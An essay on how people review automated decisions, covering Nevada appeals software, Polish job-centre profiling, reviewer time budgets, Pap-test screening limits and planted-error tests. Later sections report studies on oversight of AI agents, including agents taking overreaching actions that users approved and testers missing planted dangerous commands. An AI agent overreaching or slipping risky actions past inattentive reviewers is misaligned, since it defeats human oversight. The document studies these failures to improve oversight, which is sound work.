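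Without the software, a ruling took from ten minutes to several hours. Stanfield had earlier told The Nevada Independent that the average was three hours. By these figures, the average time would fall from three hours to between 15 and 35 minutes, but the simplest rulings would take longer.

Some of the reported benefits predate the tool's launch. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, credits the tool with cutting decision times by up to 75 percent. But disappointing accuracy delayed the launch, and the department was still preparing to introduce the tool in March 2026, so the 75 percent probably comes from tests. The tool also cannot have cleared most of the pandemic backlog, which by the director's account had fallen from more than 40,000 appeals to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, a month after the state approved the contract with Google. The Nevada Independent's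 *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece, says the department has now rolled the tool out.

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the software would save time only if the review was very cursory. I think that goes too far. Much of the time saved comes from not having to write the ruling from scratch, which Stanfield said could take up to a day in a case with several witnesses. The referee has also attended the hearing, so she can form a view before she sees the draft. In experiments, hurried people who gave their own answer before seeing advice accepted less faulty advice. But a hearing can last five hours, and 30 minutes is too short to check a draft against the whole transcript.

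The contract requires the software to be right 90 percent of the time, as judged by state employees. During testing on old appeals, it sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents. The department's director says his staff have fixed these faults. At exactly 90 percent accuracy, referees would have to find 100 wrong drafts in every 1,000. Once the software is in use, referees' agreement with its drafts will no longer be a reliable measure of its accuracy, because referees who signed every draft unread would give it a score of 100 percent.

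Investigating each disagreement could help the department improve the software, but it may also give a busy referee a reason to sign drafts. *Wrong answers, faster* argues that a referee who keeps rejecting them will seem to be causing delays.

Courts could reverse few of the rulings even if many were wrong. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo that a district court can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's on questions of fact. If the software invented a fact and the referee signed the draft, the court might have to leave the mistake in place.

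### Overrides in Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could change the category, and did so in 0.58 percent of cases, according to government figures publicised by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group.

Such a low rate could mean that the software was nearly always right or that advisers seldom checked it. According to the EDPS, advisers had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and the screen made it hard to judge whether a category suited the person. It also reports that some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. More time per person would have addressed only the workload.

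An American lawsuit alleges that the insurer UnitedHealthcare put even stronger pressure on employees to agree with software. According to a summary by NYSPMA, an association of New York podiatrists, the plaintiffs say the company wanted to keep patients' stays in nursing facilities within 1 percent of an algorithm's estimates, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them. The plaintiffs also say that 90 percent of appeals against the algorithm's decisions succeed, though that figure covers only people who chose to appeal.

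The Polish figure limits how many mistakes the advisers can have corrected. If the software put 100 of every 1,000 people in the wrong category, advisers who changed about six categories per 1,000 left at least 94 or so mistakes in place. If it was wrong about only five people in 1,000, they could have caught every mistake. Deliberately inserting some wrong categories would have shown how many the advisers caught.

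## Setting the time for human sign-off: reading time, staffing and the result of silence

Careful sign-off takes hours of reading, so an office can do it only if its reviewers have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this condition as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of cases in a period, L is the time a reviewer needs for each one, and C is the reviewer time available.

Suppose software makes 1,200 decisions a day and a person needs six minutes to check one properly. Checking them all would take 120 hours a day. Ten reviewers with six usable hours each have 60 hours in total, so if they sign off every decision, they can spend an average of three minutes on each, whether the deadline is one day or 30.

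The time reviewers have for reading matters as much as the number of reviewers. If they spend one of those three minutes copying details between systems, they have only two left to read. Moving that work to clerks would free 20 hours of reviewer time a day.

### How many minutes a case needs

The six minutes in the example is an assumption. US federal rules, published in the eCFR, limit how fast a person may check Pap tests, which are slides of cervical cells, for signs of cancer. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides a day, spread over at least eight hours, which averages 4.8 minutes each. Laboratories must not use this maximum as a target. A supervisor also sets a personal limit for each screener, partly by re-examining slides that the screener called negative, and reassesses it at least every six months.

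Many laboratories use software that picks out 22 areas of each slide for a person to look at. According to CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*, a slide counts as half a slide toward the screener's limit of 100 if she looks only at those areas, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide. If she fully examines a fifth of her slides, she can screen about 143, which leaves 3.4 minutes for each.

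That is faster than the pace at which Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, found signs of harm. Three screeners worked at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe, then aimed for about 15 percent more. Their output rose from 88 to 118 slides a day, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes. Colleagues rechecked every slide and found that the share of abnormal slides the screeners missed rose from 3.8 to 7.0 percent, though the increase was not quite statistically significant.

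The paper also reports that the share of slides found abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 percent, but its counts give 8.6 percent in one table and 9.7 percent in another. A fall to 9.7 percent could easily be chance. The screeners' accounts are clearer. The screeners said they ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine a whole slide, and two of them worked to a timer. Occasionally they couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier.

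Elsheikh later argued in CAP Today that the legal limit was too high. He cited the American Society of Cytopathology's advice that laboratories should average no more than 70 slides a day, counted the same way, in at most seven hours of screening. If a fifth of the slides are fully examined, that limit allows 100 actual slides a day, at an average of 4.2 minutes each.

### Closing the gap between cases and hours

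The office with 1,200 daily decisions has several ways to deal with its 60-hour shortfall. To compare them, suppose the software gets 120 of the 1,200 wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors in the cases they review when they have three minutes per case and 80 percent when they have six.

| What the office does | Reviewer hours a day | Wrong decisions caught a day | Cases left unread each day |
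|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reviewers read everything for three minutes | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Twenty reviewers read everything for six minutes | 120 | 96 | 0 |
| Ten reviewers read the 540 riskiest cases and 60 random others for six minutes | 60 | 79 if the riskiest 540 contain 80% of the errors, 48 if the ranking is useless | 600 take effect unread |
| Ten reviewers read for six minutes under a longer deadline | 60 | 48 | 600 join the queue |

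Hiring ten more people catches the most errors but doubles the payroll. The gain may also be temporary, because software makes it easier to submit more applications. Naito cites a month in which Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, a surge that the trade press linked to AI drafting. If the work grows by 30 percent a year, twice as many reviewers could keep up for only about 2.6 years. Limiting how many cases each applicant may submit slows the growth, but makes people with many sound applications wait. Naito's argument is theoretical and applies where anyone can submit, whereas a hospital with a stable caseload could hire enough people once.

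Reading only the riskier half of the cases costs nothing extra, but its success depends on how well the ranking picks out errors. In the example, it catches more errors than a three-minute look at every case only if at least 59 percent of the errors are among the 540 cases ranked riskiest. The 600 unread decisions also go ahead without human sign-off, so the office can't use this method where the law requires a person to approve each decision.

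Some technology companies favour this approach for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. One hope is that reviewers who see fewer requests will read them more carefully.

An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that people read requests more closely when they are asked less often. In one design, users wrote rules in advance about which actions an agent should ask them about. They then saw fewer requests for actions that overreached, but approved more of them. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users had approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically. Users saw only the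 kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about, which could explain some of the difference.

Reading the 60 random cases catches only about two errors a day, but its main purpose is to show the office what it is missing. After 20 working days, the office has read 1,200 of them, enough to estimate the rate of detectable errors among the lower-ranked cases to within about one percentage point. If that rate is high, the ranking needs fixing.

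The EDPS points out in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampling usually happens after decisions take effect, and that people outside the sample have no protection from an error. Pap test laboratories avoid the first problem. They must re-examine at least 10 percent of the cases that screeners called negative, including random cases and those of higher-risk patients, before reporting those results.

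A longer deadline suits an office whose shortage of reviewers is temporary. Suppose an office normally gets 500 cases a day, which take 50 of its 60 daily reviewer-hours, but gets 1,000 a day for one week. At six minutes per case, its reviewers finish 600 a day, so 2,000 are waiting by Friday evening. The last of those waits a little over three working days, and the backlog takes four weeks to clear. A deadline of four working days would therefore allow six minutes for every case, while a same-day deadline would cut that to 3.6 minutes during the busy week.

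If 1,200 cases arrive every day and the office can review only 600, the queue keeps growing. After ten working days it holds 6,000 cases, or ten days' work, and the office starts to miss a ten-day deadline. A 20-day deadline would delay the same problem by two weeks.

Software that decides which cases to refer to a person could also account for the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a system in which a referral carries a higher penalty when the experts are busy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) divides cases between software and a person whose accuracy changes with the number of cases already handled, and sets both a minimum and a maximum workload. Both papers propose methods for allocating cases and do not provide evidence about how a real office would perform.

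### When nobody decides in time

Even a well-staffed office will miss some deadlines, so it has to decide in advance what happens to a case when time runs out. The choice depends on which mistake the office could undo.

| Default | Where it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The office can cheaply reverse an approval, such as temporary access to a building | Bad requests succeed unread, and people may send more of them |
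| Refuse | Approval would be irreversible and the applicant can ask again, such as a request to delete records | Sound requests fail, and the office can clear its queue by ignoring it |
| Escalate | Either mistake could be irreversible and the case can't wait, such as urgent medical treatment | Senior staff need free hours |
| Hold | Waiting does little harm, such as a request to rename a street | The present situation continues, even if it is unjust |

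When an office could make either approval or refusal the default, it can compare the harm each would do. Suppose 90 of every 100 expired cases deserve approval. Approving all of them makes ten false approvals, and refusing all of them makes 90 false refusals. Approval therefore does less harm unless a false approval is more than nine times as bad as a false refusal. If the decision is reversible, the harm of a false approval is only the damage done before somebody reverses it, plus the work of reversing it. This requires someone to look for mistakes afterwards, because an error that nobody notices will not be reversed.

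Actions that have already taken effect need a separate rule for missed deadlines. If a platform has suspended a courier and nobody reviews the suspension in time, leaving the case pending keeps her out of work. Restoring her account would usually be the safer default, because the platform can suspend it again. A suspension for violence should go to a senior person instead.

Escalation fails if it only moves the shortage of time to supervisors. Suppose the ten reviewers read 600 cases properly and pass the other 600 to two supervisors, who have six usable hours each. The supervisors get 72 seconds per case, less than half of what the reviewers would have had if they had read all 1,200 cases. Escalation works for a few urgent cases a day, but not for half the workload.

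Some software already sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check in the company's programming assistant that lets safe actions go ahead and blocks risky ones. The check is meant never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the assistant goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

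No trial seems to have compared these defaults in an office where people review automated decisions, so the table is based on reasoning about their drawbacks.

### Making reviewers wait

An office could also stop reviewers from approving a case until a minimum time has passed. The best field evidence comes from hospitals. Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied five emergency departments where software began showing doctors the patient's identity before they ordered a drug or test. The doctors had to wait only 2.5 seconds before they could confirm it.

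Orders for the wrong patient fell by 30 percent, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and were still about 25 percent lower after two years. The screen added roughly two minutes to a shift, and preventing each error took an hour and a half of doctors' time. Because the screen and the delay were introduced together, we can't tell from the study how much the delay contributed.

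A randomised trial suggests that what people do during the pause matters. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) compared two checks among 4,028 hospital staff. As Columbia University's *Our Impact* explains, one group had to click once to confirm the patient's name, sex and age. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. Clicking cut the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and typing by 40 percent. Typing took 6.6 seconds per session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department*.

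Both studies counted orders that somebody cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient, so they missed errors that nobody noticed. The check they tested also involved only one fact on a screen. There seems to be no comparable trial of a minimum reading time of several minutes for a long case file, where a reviewer could open the file, answer email until the timer ran out, and then approve the case.

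A minimum also wastes time on easy cases. If 480 of the 1,200 daily cases need only one minute and the minimum is three, reviewers lose 16 of their 60 hours to waiting. With a six-minute minimum for every case, they would need 120 hours and couldn't finish. A daily maximum number of cases, like the one for Pap tests, lets a reviewer spend less time on simple cases and more on hard ones. But she can still rush and run out of cases before her shift ends, as the screeners in Elsheikh's experiment did.

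### Reasons for approving

Many offices ask for an explanation only when a reviewer disagrees with the software. Even the EDPS's advice on training reviewers mentions explanations only for rejected outputs. Asking for a reason either way would make agreeing and disagreeing take similar work, but reviewers would still tend to agree with software they knew was usually right.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest asking reviewers at important moments what assumption their approval rests on. No trial seems to have tested asking reviewers for their reasons for approval. The closest evidence is the hospital trial, in which typing in details worked better than clicking. An office could similarly ask reviewers to enter a fact that is in the file but missing from the software's summary, such as the date on a medical certificate, so that they would have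 to open the file.

Writing reasons for all 1,200 decisions, at one minute each, would take 20 hours a day, a third of the reviewers' time. Writing them only for the 600 cases that get a full review would take 10 hours. In either case, the office has to include this time in its time budget, or reviewers will take it from reading.

### Planted cases

Planting errors is the best way to test whether reviewers notice them. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who approved or refused a programming agent's actions in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

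The testers would have added little to the automated check, catching only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this difference is between different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start.

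Anthropic sells the product and used the result to justify making the automated check the default. The testers weren't protecting their own work, so they may have cared less than ordinary users. But the company's usage data fit the result. Users approve 97 percent of requests for single actions, yet reject 39 percent of the plans its agent proposes. People may examine a whole plan more carefully, though they may also just have more preferences about it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting reviewers see a finished unit of work all at once instead of approving each step.

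The study measured how well people reviewed but did not test whether planting errors makes them review better. Airport security managers plant images of weapons partly to improve screeners' performance, and the software tells screeners immediately whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends planting errors to keep people alert but gives no trial results. The practice could plausibly help, because searchers are more willing to report a target when targets are less rare.

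Five planted cases per reviewer per week, at six minutes each, would take only five of the ten reviewers' 300 hours. The office also has to make sure that a planted case can never take effect, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw.

One month would give each reviewer 20 planted cases. If she caught 16, her true rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent, which is too wide a range to justify disciplining or rewarding her. The whole team's 200 cases would give the team's rate to within about six points. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed cases to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing better.

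An office can also use planted cases to decide how much time to allow for each review. It could randomly give reviewers three, six or nine minutes for comparable cases and compare the share of planted errors they catch. If they caught 50, 80 and 82 percent, extending the limit from six minutes to nine would add very little, but if the rate were still rising steeply at nine minutes, six would be too few. Doubtful cases are hard to plant, and they might need more time than a limit chosen this way allows.

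### Bunching and other warning signs

Most offices already record when people make decisions, so checking whether decisions bunch up just before the deadline takes little work. Bunching alone doesn't show that the last-minute decisions are worse. To test that, the office can compare how many planted errors reviewers catch on the last day and on other days.

Mitchell and colleagues list other signs of inattention. Reading times may fall while the approval rate stays the same. Reviewers may disagree with the software less as a shift goes on, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. But reviewers would also disagree less if the software had improved, and practice can shorten reading times, so these signs, like bunching, can have causes other than inattention.

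No trial seems to have tested whether watching for decisions that bunch near the deadline improves them. When the US patent office reduced bunching by rewarding each day saved, accuracy didn't detectably change. An office that only wants a smoother workload could stagger its due dates. If reviewers also miss more planted errors near the deadline, the office should review those approvals again before they take effect, and reserve some of its 60 hours for that.
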